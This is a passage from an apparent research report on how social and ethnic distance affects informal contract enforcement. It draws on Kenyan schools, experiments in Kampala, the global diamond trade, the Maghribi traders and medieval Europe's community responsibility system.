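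That chance averaged 0.23. Local funding per pupil was about 29 Kenyan shillings lower in areas of average diversity than in areas with a single group, a difference of roughly 20 per cent of the mean. Diverse areas also had fewer desks per pupil. They did no worse on what the central government paid for, such as the number of teachers per pupil and the teachers' education, which suggests that the problem was getting neighbours to contribute.

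The shortfall came from the harambees, and Miguel and Gugerty found no significant difference in school fees. They take this as support for their theory, since ethnic peers could see what each family gave at a harambee. But fees came under public pressure too, which makes the contrast less clear. Ten of the twelve headmasters they interviewed regularly read out the names of parents who were late with payments, and one said that parents who had paid "become very bitter, and help us collect money from others". But schools could also temporarily suspend pupils over unpaid fees, a threat that works on parents of any ethnic group.

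The most direct evidence on punishment comes from the minutes of school committee meetings in 1997. Committees in areas of average diversity threatened or pressured parents 31 per cent less often than committees in homogeneous areas. They recorded about as much routine business, so careless minute-taking probably doesn't explain the gap. But the average committee recorded only about three threats in the year, so the difference amounts to about one threat. The minutes also rarely identify the parents a committee threatened, so nobody can check whether it was minority families who went unpunished for not paying.

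Miguel and Gugerty concede that weak local support for schooling could have caused both the low funding and the lack of threats, and that a committee planning fewer fundraisers has less need to threaten anyone. But families in diverse areas bought about as many textbooks for their own children as families elsewhere, so they don't seem to have cared less about education. The results for 667 communal wells are similar but weaker. Areas of average diversity were 6 percentage points less likely to have a working well, and the estimate is just short of conventional statistical significance after accounting for similarities between neighbouring wells.

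Diversity doesn't reduce every kind of public good. *Ethnic heterogeneity and public goods provision in Zambia* reports that more diverse districts did better on some measures, particularly welfare outcomes connected with public services. Wimmer (2015) argues that the usual negative link between countries' diversity and their public services is spurious, because states that were weak in the past left behind both diverse populations and poor services. Neither finding weakens the Kenyan one much. The Kenyan schools were all in two districts under the same state, and a government can build a clinic in a diverse district without relying on gossip. But both are good reasons not to assume that informal enforcement has failed in every diverse place with poor services.

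### Strangers in Kampala

The Kenyan data reveal little about why people contribute less in mixed areas. *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments on this question with 300 randomly chosen residents of a poor and very diverse part of Kampala, Uganda. The experiments tested whether people of the same ethnic group want the same things, care more about each other, work better together, find each other more easily, or expect different behaviour from each other.

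Shared tastes explained little, since people's preferences hardly differed by ethnic group when Habyarimana and colleagues asked whether drains, rubbish collection or security mattered most and how the neighbourhood should provide them. This is also some evidence against a conflict of norms in that neighbourhood, although people who all want clean drains can still disagree about whose job it is to clean them.

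People were also no more generous to members of their own ethnic group than to others when they gave anonymously. In one game, each participant received ten coins worth 1,000 Ugandan shillings in total, about a day's income, and could share them with two people shown in photographs on a screen. The recipients would never learn who the giver was. Participants gave away nearly half the money on average.

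There was also little evidence that pairs from the same group worked together better than mixed pairs. Each pair had to assemble a small jigsaw puzzle by talking over a partition that hid each player's pieces. Same-group pairs succeeded 48 per cent of the time and mixed pairs 38 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To test how easily people could find each other, the experimenters sent 148 participants to look for a stranger in a parish, with only a name and a photograph. The reward for finding the person within three hours was more than half a month's average income. Searchers found 43 per cent of strangers from their own ethnic group and 28 per cent of those from other groups. A gap that large between two samples of this size would arise by chance a little under one time in ten, so the evidence is only moderately strong. Still, it fits the idea that a person who cheats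 someone from their own group is easier to track down.

The clearest result came when recipients could see who was giving. The experimenters classed as egoists the roughly 40 per cent of participants who had always kept a coin for themselves in an earlier game. Egoists treated everyone alike when they gave anonymously, but when recipients could see them, they gave between 23 and 52 shillings more to members of their own group than to others, depending on how the experimenters defined the group. The more generous participants showed no such favouritism. Selfish people seem to have behaved better towards their own group because they expected consequences if they didn't.

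Nobody could punish a stingy giver in that game, so the experimenters had to infer that the egoists were worried about consequences. They tested this with another game, in which two players each had 1,000 shillings and could keep it or put it into a joint project. The project increased the money by half and split it equally between them. If both contributed, each ended up with 1,500, but if only one did, he ended up with 750 and the other with 1,750. Players contributed 56 per cent of the time, and were 18 percentage points more likely to do so with someone they probably took to be from their own group.

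Then Habyarimana and colleagues added a third player, who could pay 500 shillings to wipe out another player's earnings. Contributions rose to 62 per cent, and the ethnic gap disappeared. The threat of punishment did not work best within an ethnic group, although they had expected it to. This is encouraging for mixed communities because it suggests that people who doubt strangers will punish them will respond to a punisher they can see.

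The effect might not have lasted, however. Among the more generous punishers, 58 per cent punished a player who kept the money when all three people came from the same ethnic group, but only 35 per cent did so in mixed groups. The players could not notice this difference because the experimenters gave them no results until all the games were over. In a real neighbourhood, people would gradually learn that punishment was less likely in mixed groups.

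Participants also guessed other people's ethnic group correctly only about half the time. If people are honest mainly with those they think belong to their own group, some will also be honest with an outsider who looks and sounds local, because they mistake the outsider for a member.

### How much does diversity reduce trust?

Two places in East Africa can't show how general the problem is. Far more research addresses a related but different question, whether people in diverse places trust each other less. In *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020) combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies. After allowing for the other factors in each study, they found a partial correlation of −0.0256 between diversity and trust, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one.

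They rightly call this "rather modest". Trust varies much more between individuals than between places, so the correlation could hardly be stronger than about −0.32 even if diversity explained every difference between places. On the same assumptions, diversity accounts for about 0.66 per cent of those differences. The estimate is precise enough to rule out chance, but someone who knew only a neighbourhood's diversity would have almost no idea how trusting its residents were.

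The link between diversity and lower trust was about twice as strong for trust in neighbours as for trust in people in general, and almost three times as strong when diversity was measured in a neighbourhood rather than across a country. People in diverse places also trusted their own ethnic group slightly less, which simple hostility to outsiders wouldn't explain. Perhaps residents of mixed areas know fewer of the people around them, so less gossip circulates and people of every background feel less closely watched. Dinesen and colleagues discuss this possibility, but the studies they reviewed mostly compare different places at one point in time and can't establish it.

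An earlier review by Schaeffer, in *Ethnic diversity, public goods provision and social cohesion*, counted over 480 findings from 172 studies. Slightly more findings supported a harmful effect of ethnic diversity than contradicted it, and support was more common where ethnic boundaries were salient or the study areas were small. This is consistent with an effect that operates among neighbours rather than at the national level.

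Some of the effect may wear off over time. *Hunkering Down or Catching Up?*, a study of German households by Dochow-Sondershaus (2024), estimated how much contact people would have with their neighbours if everyone stayed in the same area for the same length of time, and found that the area's share of ethnic minorities had no long-term effect on that contact. Contact is arguably a better guide to enforcement than trust is, because neighbours who talk can pass on news about each other. *Humans adapt to social diversity over time* (2019) argues that diverse places give people more chances to meet, and that contact between groups reliably improves relations. The title of a Nuffield Foundation summary, *Societies take four to eight years to adjust to religious diversity*, suggests how long this might take. A community that takes in one wave of newcomers could then recover within a decade, but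 one that keeps taking in new people may always be adjusting.

### Can strangers close the distance?

Leeson argues that people can change much of their social distance from a group, which this report has so far treated as fixed. He grants that nobody can easily change their ethnicity, but a trader can learn a language, adopt a religion, dress differently or write contracts the way the locals do. Leeson thinks these changes help locals recognize honest traders because they take time and money. A stranger who plans to stay can earn enough over years of trade to make that investment worthwhile, unlike one who plans to cheat and leave.

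Suppose a stranger who deals honestly with a new group earns 1 per period, from now on, for as long as he stays. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, this is worth 10 in total. A stranger who cheats in the first period gets 1 + 5 = 6 and then nothing, because the members still warn each other. If learning the group's customs costs 7, a patient stranger gains 3 overall and a cheat loses 1. Members can therefore safely trade with anyone who has learned the customs, even if they know nothing else about him.

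In this example, proving good faith uses up 70 per cent of the value of the trade, and a requirement below 6 would let cheats in. The method also fails if cheating is too profitable. If cheating gained 10 instead of 5, even a patient stranger would learn the customs, cheat and leave with more than he could have earned honestly. The customs must also be of little use elsewhere. If the same language and religion give access to three separate communities, a cheat can give up 7 once to learn them and collect 6 three times.

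Leeson's working paper uses documents that international merchants left between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, and Leeson's 2008 journal article uses trade between groups in precolonial Africa. If large numbers of strangers traded there without a government to enforce their bargains, at least some diverse populations can manage without one. It is harder to show that costly customs were the reason, because shared customs also make business easier by helping people understand each other and agree on what counts as a breach. Traders might have adopted them even if there had been no cheats to screen out.

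Leeson's argument also applies only where a group can turn people away, because his stranger adopts its customs to get something it can refuse him. This was not true of the Luo and Teso minorities in Kenya. Their children already had places at the local school, and President Moi had repeatedly declared that no child should be refused a primary education over unpaid fees. A family could gain little by adopting Luhya customs. In Miguel and Gugerty's model it would even lose, because as a full member of the majority it would face the majority's pressure to pay.

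## What happened to the diamond traders' system when the trade went global?

Wholesale diamond dealers can go to court, but they mostly settle disputes among themselves. For centuries, most dealers belonged to Jewish communities in a handful of cities. From the 1980s they had to share the trade with Indian dealers who spoke other languages and followed another religion, so their history is a test of how newcomers affect informal enforcement.

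Diamonds pass through many hands between the mine and the jeweller. De Beers, which long controlled most of the world's supply, sells boxes of uncut stones at take-it-or-leave-it prices to a short list of approved buyers, known as sightholders. Sightholders sell smaller parcels to dealers, who have the stones cut or sell them on. Much of this trading takes place in bourses, private exchanges in cities such as Antwerp, New York, Tel Aviv and Mumbai. Richman estimates in the 2008 chapter *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that diamonds in retail jewellery are worth about 75 per cent more than they were at the mine. Dealers earn part of that increase by finding the buyer who values a particular stone most.

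### Why courts can't secure a credit sale

In a credit sale, the buyer takes the diamonds now and pays later, so until then the seller has only the buyer's promise. Dealers rely on such sales because few of them can pay for a large parcel at once, and because demand is seasonal. Between 30 and 40 per cent of American retail sales fall in November and December, according to a reader's summary of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* (2017).

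The buyer, meanwhile, has something very easy to steal. A pound of diamonds can be worth more than $30 million, the economist Lee Benham notes in a review of the book for the Independent Institute. Few owners can prove that a particular stone is theirs, so a thief can sell it back into the ordinary trade. A court can order him to pay, but by then he and the diamonds may be in another country. Contract law also normally awards victims no more than they lost. If courts made half of all defaulters pay, someone who kept $1 million of stones would come out $500,000 ahead on average.

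Lenders in other trades protect themselves with collateral or a legal claim on the goods. Diamond dealers have systematically rejected these protections, according to Richman (2006) in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein argued that dealers opt out of the legal system because their own arbitrators are quicker and know more about diamonds. Richman thinks they have little choice, because no court can reliably make a diamond dealer pay.

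Bernstein's and Richman's accounts may both be partly right. If informal enforcement weakens, Bernstein's account implies that dealers can fall back on the courts and put up with more delay and more mistakes. Under Richman's, they will have to give less credit, or large companies will have to take over the work of independent dealers.

### Arbitration, family and faith

The New York Diamond Dealers Club dates from 1931 and had about 1,800 members in 2006. Members must bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club can fine or suspend anyone who goes to a state court instead. The arbitrators can draw on secular law, Jewish law or common sense, and don't have to follow earlier rulings. They can also set a penalty to suit the case, whereas a court would normally award only enough to cover the victim's loss.

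The club keeps an award secret as long as the loser pays promptly, so a dealer who honestly misjudged a deal needn't lose his reputation. If he doesn't pay, the club makes that public and other dealers boycott him. They are also supposed to boycott anyone who still deals with him, which is a real-world version of the norm Axelrod added to his simulation, under which agents punished those who had failed to punish. Bourses in other countries recognise the club's awards, so a defaulter from New York can't simply start again in Antwerp.

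Publicity and boycotts deter only people with a future in the trade. In the base case of the honesty condition, a dealer who plans to retire after three more periods expects to lose at most 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) = 1.95 by cheating, less than the 5 he would gain. Richman found that family businesses solve this problem. A dealer whose children will inherit his good name still has a lot to lose in his last deal, and if he cares about their income as much as his own, the expected loss is again 7.2.

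Many cutters and brokers have no family firm to pass on. In New York they are often ultra-Orthodox Jews of modest means who carry other people's diamonds, sometimes worth millions of dollars. They could make a fortune by running off with the stones, but they would lose their place in a community that shapes nearly everything they do. Benham recounts that when Richman asked one such man why he didn't take the stones and go, he replied, "Where would I go?" In the terms of the honesty condition, his exit option had almost no value.

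The same close ties keep out honest people who lack them. *Commerce Without Law* (Gulati and Weidemaier, 2017), a short discussion of Richman's book, lists hostility to outsiders, capture by insiders, secrecy and an unwillingness to innovate among the system's faults. Richman quotes an Indian exporter who blamed the small size of his business on having no brother he could send to live in Antwerp. A more open trade might therefore be worth some loss of trust.

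### The Palanpuri Jains

The most successful entrants were Jains, members of a religious minority, from Palanpur in the Indian state of Gujarat. Palanpuri cutters had long run small workshops that had little to do with the world market. Antwerp already had 25 Jain families in 1937, but the main expansion came in the 1980s, when Palanpuri entrepreneurs asked master craftsmen in their home villages to guide large cutting factories. The entrepreneurs had cheap labour and relatives abroad. They also had a new supply of stones, because De Beers had begun selling some of its industrial diamonds as "near-gems".

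By 2008 India polished nine out of ten of the world's diamonds, or around 60 per cent by value, and employed over 700,000 people to do it. Indians made up 2 per cent of the New York club's members in the late 1980s and about 15 per cent by 2006, and one of them won a seat on its board. Antwerp's Jewish merchants lost ground, and Israel's cutting industry declined steadily. Benham estimates that Jains now handle 80 per cent of the diamonds sold worldwide.

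The Jains brought a strong reputation network of their own, which could limit the trouble that the theory of social distance predicts from so many entrants with a different language and religion. They relied on family firms, and their community could ostracise a cheat as a last resort. Gómez's *Precious Resolution* uses interviews with people in the trade to study how Jain merchants arbitrate disputes among themselves. *Stateless Commerce* contrasts the Jains' reliance on consensus and rehabilitation with the Jewish merchants' reliance on authority and legal codes, but both groups could make their members keep promises.

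Richman argues that this background gave the Jains an advantage abroad. They had learned to trade without courts in Gujarat and could do the same in Antwerp, unlike newcomers who depended on contracts and lawyers. Jewish merchants therefore lost much of their business to competitors who kept their word and charged less, so the norm itself did not fail.

The Jains soon faced new entrants themselves. Kathiawari families, who used to work for them as cutters and managers, control more than half of the diamond trade in Surat, according to *Stateless Commerce*. The economist Kaivan Munshi documents how a community network helped the Kanbi Patels move from farming into the international diamond business within one generation, which suggests that a trading network doesn't need centuries to form.

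### Trade between networks

Two networks that each keep their own members honest can still fail to prevent cheating between them, and trade between them can weaken discipline inside each. In the earlier example of two groups that share no news, a trader who did four-fifths of his business with his own group stayed honest with its members. If a dealer does only half of his trade in his own network, cheating a member of either network loses him only 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6, so he will cheat anyone. He will start to cheat members of his own network once more than about 31 per cent of his trade is outside it, even though they are as strict as ever.

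This exaggerates the danger for diamond dealers, who could also lose friends and standing at home. But it shows how much depends on getting news from one network to the other. If both refuse to deal with a cheat, his expected loss is 7.2 again.

Each community has a reason to punish members who cheat outsiders, just as village elders do when they want to keep trading with the next village. Richman thought that punishing them would take "substantial political resolve", and that it would get harder as each community grew and its members knew one another less well. He said Antwerp and New York had managed it so far, despite the burden. The bourses provided a common tribunal and some common customs. For example, dealers of every background seal a bargain with the word *mazel*, meaning luck.

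One of the best-documented quarrels was between two of the older centres, New York and Israel. *Arbitration Justice in Absentia* (Even-Zohar, 2008), a column by a veteran diamond journalist, describes how a New York panel ordered a member of the Israel Diamond Exchange to pay $640,000 after a hearing he did not attend. He had asked for a later date. The New York club said it had faxed him a new one, with copies to four of his offices and to the Israeli bourse, but he and the bourse's legal adviser both denied receiving it. He also said the company that owed the money belonged to his brother. An Israeli panel would almost automatically have waited another week for him, but New York's rules allowed the hearing to go ahead.

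Even-Zohar wrote that some members believed Israeli panels always ruled against New Yorkers and New York panels always ruled against Israelis. He did not know whether this was true, but he saw a "serious erosion" of the trust that made bourses honour each other's awards. As he reported in *Arbitration in Absentia* (2008), both sides later took the award to a New York court, a step the arbitration system was meant to make unnecessary. Differences in the rules and suspicion of a distant tribunal seem to have been enough to erode trust. A lack of ethnic ties is an unlikely explanation, because Jewish merchants were prominent in both cities.

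### The loss of trust

Later accounts are bleaker. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) describes how diamond merchants have lost trust in one another and in the industry's arbitration. Richman treats this as a lesson about the limits of reputation-based trade in a modern economy. The summary of *Stateless Commerce*, also published in 2017, links the breakdown to globalisation and the growth of impersonal business. According to the summary, a small percentage of dishonest dealers is enough to cause it.

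A simple calculation makes that last claim plausible. A dealer who makes 10 per cent on each credit sale breaks even if one buyer in eleven disappears without paying. If he makes only 2 per cent, he breaks even at one in 51. Dealers with thin margins can therefore stop selling on credit while nearly all their buyers are still honest.

Even-Zohar went further in *Exit Interview With Chaim Even-Zohar*, published by the American jewellery trade magazine JCK when he retired, and said that trust-based commerce had disappeared. The founding families had known each other well, but the better-educated children and grandchildren who later ran the companies mostly lacked that closeness. This fits Richman's worry about declining familiarity among traders, although a change of generation could have had this effect even if the trade had never grown.

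Scandals gave dealers reason to doubt their institutions as well as each other. Rapaport's *GIA's Bribery Scandal* (2005) asked whether graders at the Gemological Institute of America, whose reports buyers rely on to judge a stone, had taken bribes to give diamonds higher grades. Even-Zohar says the affair involved dozens of companies. A column on the trade website IDEX Online alleged that the New York club had learned of the fraud early, through one of its own arbitrations. If so, the secrecy of arbitration, which protects dealers who pay their debts, also kept everyone else from being warned. Even-Zohar's newsletter also exposed mismanagement at the club, whose president resigned four hours later.

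The bourses tried to repair their tribunals, so "autopsy" may be too strong a word. Israel's bourse decided to have a retired judge preside over disputes worth $400,000 or more. A spokeswoman for the Israel Diamond Institute Group of Companies said in National Jeweler's *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange* that no single case had prompted the change. A lawyer who had handled many arbitrations told JCK that the New York club had "done a great job of restoring credibility" to its tribunal, which implies that the tribunal had lost credibility but could regain it.

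### Were the newcomers to blame?

The diamond trade changed in several other ways over the same decades, and some of those changes would have tempted dealers to cheat even without newcomers.

For much of the twentieth century, De Beers gave the leading dealers, known as sightholders, a strong reason to behave. It could drop a sightholder at any time without explanation, and in the 1960s it controlled close to 100 per cent of the world's uncut diamonds. By 2006 its share was about 65 per cent, so losing its favour mattered less. In 2000 De Beers announced a sales policy, Supplier of Choice, that encouraged sightholders to sell directly to retailers. One dealers' leader told JCK that sightholders had become "suddenly reluctant" to sell to small dealers. Small dealers who can't get stones have less to gain from a good reputation.

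*Stateless Commerce* presents De Beers's move into cutting and retail as a response to failing trust, arguing that a company can take over work it no longer trusts middlemen to do. But De Beers had other motives. *An Era of Sweeping Change in Diamond and colored Stone Production Markets* reports that it wanted to shed the burden of a stockpile worth more than $4.8 billion and to comply with European competition rules. Richman himself suggested in 2008 that De Beers might simply be losing market share and trying to make money from its famous name. The move is therefore weak evidence that trust had already failed.

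Even-Zohar also blames Supplier of Choice for encouraging debt, because it judged buyers by their return on capital. A dealer who earns $10 on $100 of his own money has a return of 10 per cent. If he borrows $80 of it at 5 per cent interest, he keeps $6 on the remaining $20, a return of 30 per cent. A banker quoted in Rapaport's *Credit Crunch* said that debt in rough trading and manufacturing grew from about $5 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2014. According to Rapaport's *Rough Bubble Bust*, some cutters bought rough stones mainly to get loans and came to think of the bank's money as their own. Gossip and shunning do little to protect a bank, since it isn't part of the community.

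Then margins shrank, and JCK's *Apocalypse Now?* describes a chain of defaults in India, including a reported $100 million insolvency at one company. Many manufacturers blamed De Beers and the Russian producer Alrosa for raising the price of rough stones. Standard Chartered stopped financing diamond traders and polishers in 2016, after a spike in defaults. According to Rapaport's *A Run for Its Money*, outstanding loans to the middle of the trade fell from $16 billion in 2013 to a little over $13 billion in 2017. Dealers who expect to go bankrupt next year have little future business to protect, whichever community they belong to.

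The internet made individual partners easier to replace. In Rapaport News' *New York Adapting to Changing Diamond Market* (2014), the New York club's managing director said that online listings had weakened long-term relationships, though he still considered arbitration the club's key service.

Lab-grown diamonds made cheating more profitable and harder to notice. When Even-Zohar first wrote about undisclosed synthetic stones in 2012, he thought the problem was limited to a single parcel in Belgium, but it was much bigger. Producers of detection machines then made more of them, which made expensive fakes harder to sell. In 2024 prosecutors accused a Manhattan dealer of pretending to weigh fellow merchants' diamonds, including stones worth $185,000 and $75,000, and swapping them for lab-grown ones with forged inscriptions. He already had a history of gemstone fraud, according to Fortune's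 *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers* (2024). If the charges are true, his victims either had not heard about his past or dealt with him anyway.

Each explanation would leave different traces:

| Possible cause | Why more dealers would cheat | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants from other networks | Victims can't warn the cheat's own network | More unpaid awards between communities than within them |
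| Growth inside each network | Dealers know less about one another | More unpaid awards within the communities that grew fastest |
| De Beers's sales policy | Good standing earns small dealers less | Defaults that begin among dealers who lost their supply |
| Debt and thin margins | Failing dealers have no future to protect | Defaults in every community when profits and lending fall, and fewer when they recover |
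| Online listings | Dealers can easily find new partners | More defaults on the kinds of stone that sell well online |
| Lab-grown stones | Fakes are cheap and hard to spot | More swaps as synthetics spread, and fewer where dealers have detectors |

The public evidence gives little support to the idea that entrants from another culture broke the system. The Jains had been expanding for two decades when Richman wrote in 2008 that trade between communities was working. The later defaults hit India's own industry hard, even though dealers there had community ties, and debt and thin margins explain those defaults better than cultural distance does. Arbitration records could settle much of the question because they list who failed to pay whom, but the bourses keep most of them secret.

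Growth inside each network is harder to rule out. Richman and Even-Zohar, both close observers, thought that dealers no longer knew each other well enough, but neither measured this. Berger (1998) had already argued, in a thesis on Israel's diamond industry, that trust and reputation gave firms less of an advantage as the market became more rationalised. That was before Supplier of Choice and the scare over synthetics, so neither can be the whole explanation.

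### Conflict diamonds and the trade since 2025

The dealers' norms protected dealers but not people outside the trade. Rebel movements in Angola, Sierra Leone and Ivory Coast funded wars by selling diamonds, which dealers bought and mixed with other stones in Antwerp. A buyer who paid on time had met his obligation under these norms, whatever the seller did with the money.

A campaign led by Global Witness threatened to spoil the diamond's romantic image, and in 2002 the industry and governments responded with the Kimberley Process. It requires every international shipment of rough diamonds to have a tamper-resistant container and a government certificate of origin, which customs officers in the importing country check. Richman wrote in 2008 that nobody yet knew how well it worked. The rules reassure jewellery buyers about a stone's origin, but they don't help dealers collect payment.

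The bourses still operate, and arbitration was among the topics the president of their world federation discussed in March 2025 in Rapaport's *WFDB's Yoram Dvash on Tariffs, Russia and Marketing Diamonds*. De Beers has meanwhile reduced its sightholders from about 100 in 2008 to about 70 by early 2026, and then to between 45 and 50, as Biesheuvel reported in *De Beers Makes Sweeping Cuts to Its Elite Diamond-Buying Club* (2026). Richman's theory predicts roughly this pattern of less credit and fewer, larger buyers when trust fails. But a slump in demand and competition from synthetic stones would produce the same result, and De Beers was facing both.

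## Why did older merchant networks decline?

The diamond trade changed in so many ways at once that nobody can isolate the effect of its newcomers. Three older trading systems have at least come to an end. They belonged to the Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean whom historians call the Maghribi traders, the towns of medieval Europe, and the Armenian silk merchants of New Julfa in Iran. Growth clearly helped to end only one of the three, the towns' system.

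### The Maghribi traders

A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could sell goods in Palermo without travelling there if he had an agent in the city. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The Maghribi merchants, who came from North Africa west of Egypt and from other western Muslim lands, dealt with this problem in a way that has become the standard historical example of informal enforcement. Historians know about it from letters in the storeroom of a Fustat synagogue, which kept discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

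Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that these merchants mostly hired one another as agents and avoided anyone who had cheated a fellow member. In Greif's account, even merchants who had not been cheated had a reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat cost more to keep honest.

In the base case, an agent has a one-in-nine chance each period of losing his job through no fault of his own, perhaps because a trade route shifts. An agent with a good name soon finds another employer, so he will stay honest if the work pays him about 0.7 per period more than he could earn elsewhere. A known cheat who loses his job won't find another in the group, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and an employer would have to pay him about 1.6 to keep him honest.

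An outsider costs as much to hire as a known cheat, even if he has always been honest, because he doesn't expect other members to hire him later and so gains little from a good reputation among them. According to Greif, this is why the Maghribis rarely used Italian Jews as agents, although they thought trade with the Christian world was the most profitable. The group could still grow through marriage. Some Maghribis in Egypt married into local Jewish merchant families and then moved more of their trade to the Syrian coast, where those families already did business.

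Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's account of a merchant coalition. They pointed out that Maghribi merchants registered partnerships in court, had judges certify their letters and accounts, and sued over debts in both Jewish and Muslim courts. The authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Some merchants also had Muslim partners, who had little reason to fear a boycott by Jewish merchants. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition operating.

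They also doubted that news travelled fast enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to another in Jerusalem a year after he had died. But a boycott can still deter cheating when news is slow. If a period is a year and the punishment starts three years late, the expected loss from cheating in the base case falls from 7.2 to 5.2, still more than the gain of 5. With a delay of four years, it falls to 4.7, less than the gain. Greif adds that not every merchant has to hear of every offence, as long as merchants can find out about an agent before hiring him.

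False rumours are a more serious problem. The letters contain many indignant denials, and a merchant in Palermo told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said. A boycott based on gossip sometimes punishes honest people, which makes honesty less valuable to everyone.

Greif replied case by case, and some of the argument depended on the meaning of single words. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that people believed he had embezzled another Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie took a reference to a "court" to mean that someone had accused him before judges. Greif says that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. Abūn said that one correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody would go into business with him. This was almost certainly punishment by people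 he had not harmed.

Other cases are more ambiguous. A merchant named Khallūf sold a partner's pepper cheaply, later sold his own for more, and shared the extra profit with him although no law required it. He could plausibly have been protecting his reputation, as Greif thinks, or seeking an easy end to an unsatisfactory partnership, as Edwards and Ogilvie think.

Greif also counted the lawsuits and found at most four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the sources his critics cited. The critics had cited one of these disputes 13 times. Gil edited the letters, and at most six of the 745 documents in his main collection are court papers from trade disputes. By contrast, 13 cases concern the estates of agents who died abroad, even though each agent left only one estate and might work for dozens of merchants.

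These counts can't settle the matter, because a court that deters cheating will also hear few cases, as Greif acknowledges. How the courts performed is better evidence. In 1085 a merchant in Alexandria sought to sue a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts since about 1075. He acted only after hearing that the partner was in Fustat, and the two had never drawn up a legal contract. Courts that worked this slowly are unlikely to have kept distant agents honest.

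The number of outside partners is less certain. Greif estimates that Muslims made up under 2 per cent of the agents and partners of the Maghribis whose letters survive. In Genoa, foreigners carried or received at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The Maghribi letters may undercount Muslim agents, because they were found in a synagogue storeroom, where letters from Muslims were less likely to be kept. At least one big Maghribi merchant employed a scribe to write to Muslim agents in Arabic script. Greif thinks this bias is small, since the storeroom also held many papers in Arabic script.

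The two sides have moved closer than their tone suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts for debts, estates and the settling of accounts. Goldberg, whose 2012 book reconstructed these merchants' business world, told a conference in 2011 that nobody could easily dismiss the evidence for reputation. Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, suggests treating the merchants as clusters joined by bridges. That would fit the theory that cooperation is easiest in cliques, without requiring all the Maghribis to have acted as one body.

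The Maghribis do not seem to have declined because they grew or admitted outsiders. In the eleventh century, crusades, conquests and Europe's growing economy began to shift Mediterranean shipping from Muslim to Christian hands, and by the twelfth century war had broken up many Muslim trade routes. In earlier work, Greif wrote that Egypt's rulers eventually forced the Maghribis out of long-distance trade, after which the group merged into other Jewish communities. Their reluctance to hire outsiders may have kept them from following trade to Europe. If so, the group declined partly because it had stayed small and uniform.

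### When a whole town answered for a debt

European merchants found a way to lend to strangers without a shared religion or a shared circle of friends. Greif calls it the community responsibility system, and describes it in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. No state could then enforce contracts across most of Europe, but many towns governed themselves and had courts of their own. These courts favoured local people. The system nevertheless got fair treatment for strangers out of them, roughly as follows:

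1. A London merchant lends money to a man from Lincoln whom he has never met and doesn't expect to meet again.
2. The man goes home without paying, and the lender complains to London's court.
3. If the court believes the lender, it seizes the goods of any Lincoln merchants who happen to be in London and demands compensation from Lincoln.
4. Lincoln's court looks into the complaint. If it agrees, it fines the defaulter enough to cover the debt and the costs, and pays London.
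5. London's court compensates the lender and gives the other Lincoln merchants their goods back.

If Lincoln refuses, London keeps the goods and its merchants stop lending to anyone from Lincoln. Lincoln's court therefore punishes its own citizen because his default would otherwise harm his neighbours. It pays up as long as

V + S ≥ D

where V is what Lincoln's merchants expect to gain from future trade with London, S is the value of the seized goods, and D is the cost of settling the dispute. Suppose the loan, interest and legal costs come to 120. If Lincoln has 30 traders who each expect to gain 3 from future trade, V is only 90, so London needs to hold goods worth at least 30. If Lincoln has 50 such traders, V is 150 and London need not hold any goods at all. London must also prefer future lending to simply keeping everything it can seize.

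Growth at first made the system gentler. Florence's twelfth-century treaties included threats to seize goods, but by the early fourteenth century foreign merchants normally had a month to leave with their property before any seizure began.

The system also solved two problems with relying on reputation alone. A merchant on his last journey had no future trade to lose, but his town could still fine him when he got home. Diamond dealers needed sons in the business to get the same effect. Victims also had a reason to report a default, because they got their money back, whereas someone who only warns others about a cheat often gains nothing.

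A lender needed to know who the borrower was and where he came from. This was difficult when nobody carried a picture of himself and most commoners had no surname, so towns vouched for their people. At the Champagne fairs in France, merchants from one town often lodged together and had their own scribe and consul. A contract in the scribe's hand was evidence that the borrower belonged to the town.

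Greif found the system all over western Europe. Clauses regulating it appear in the charters of English towns that held 65 per cent of the urban population by 1256, and in 33 of the 44 surviving treaties that Florence made before 1300. It could affect people who had little to do with trade, such as the students in Bologna who were already asking for immunity from seizure in 1155.

Courts could honestly disagree about whether anyone had defaulted. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told Florence's court that the heirs of a man from Pisa owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her the right to retaliate. Such disputes interrupted trade for a while and often ended without full compensation. Greif argues that these interruptions deterred towns from making false claims or falsely denying valid ones.

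### How the towns outgrew it

The system helped trade expand, and the towns grew larger, richer and more numerous. By the late thirteenth century this growth was making it harder to tell who belonged to which town, hold on to defaulters, and keep the towns' own citizens in favour of the system.

In a small town everyone knows who the citizens are, but in a large one a stranger from the nearby countryside can pass as a citizen, borrow money and disappear. At the English fair of St Ives in 1275, the court held merchants from Leicester liable for Thomas Coventry's debt, though they said he had never belonged to their community. Coventry turned up, admitted being from Leicester, and sued his accusers for the harm they had done him. They answered that they were Londoners and that the court had no power over them. Moore, a historian of the fair, found that many such cases turned into long arguments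 about who belonged where.

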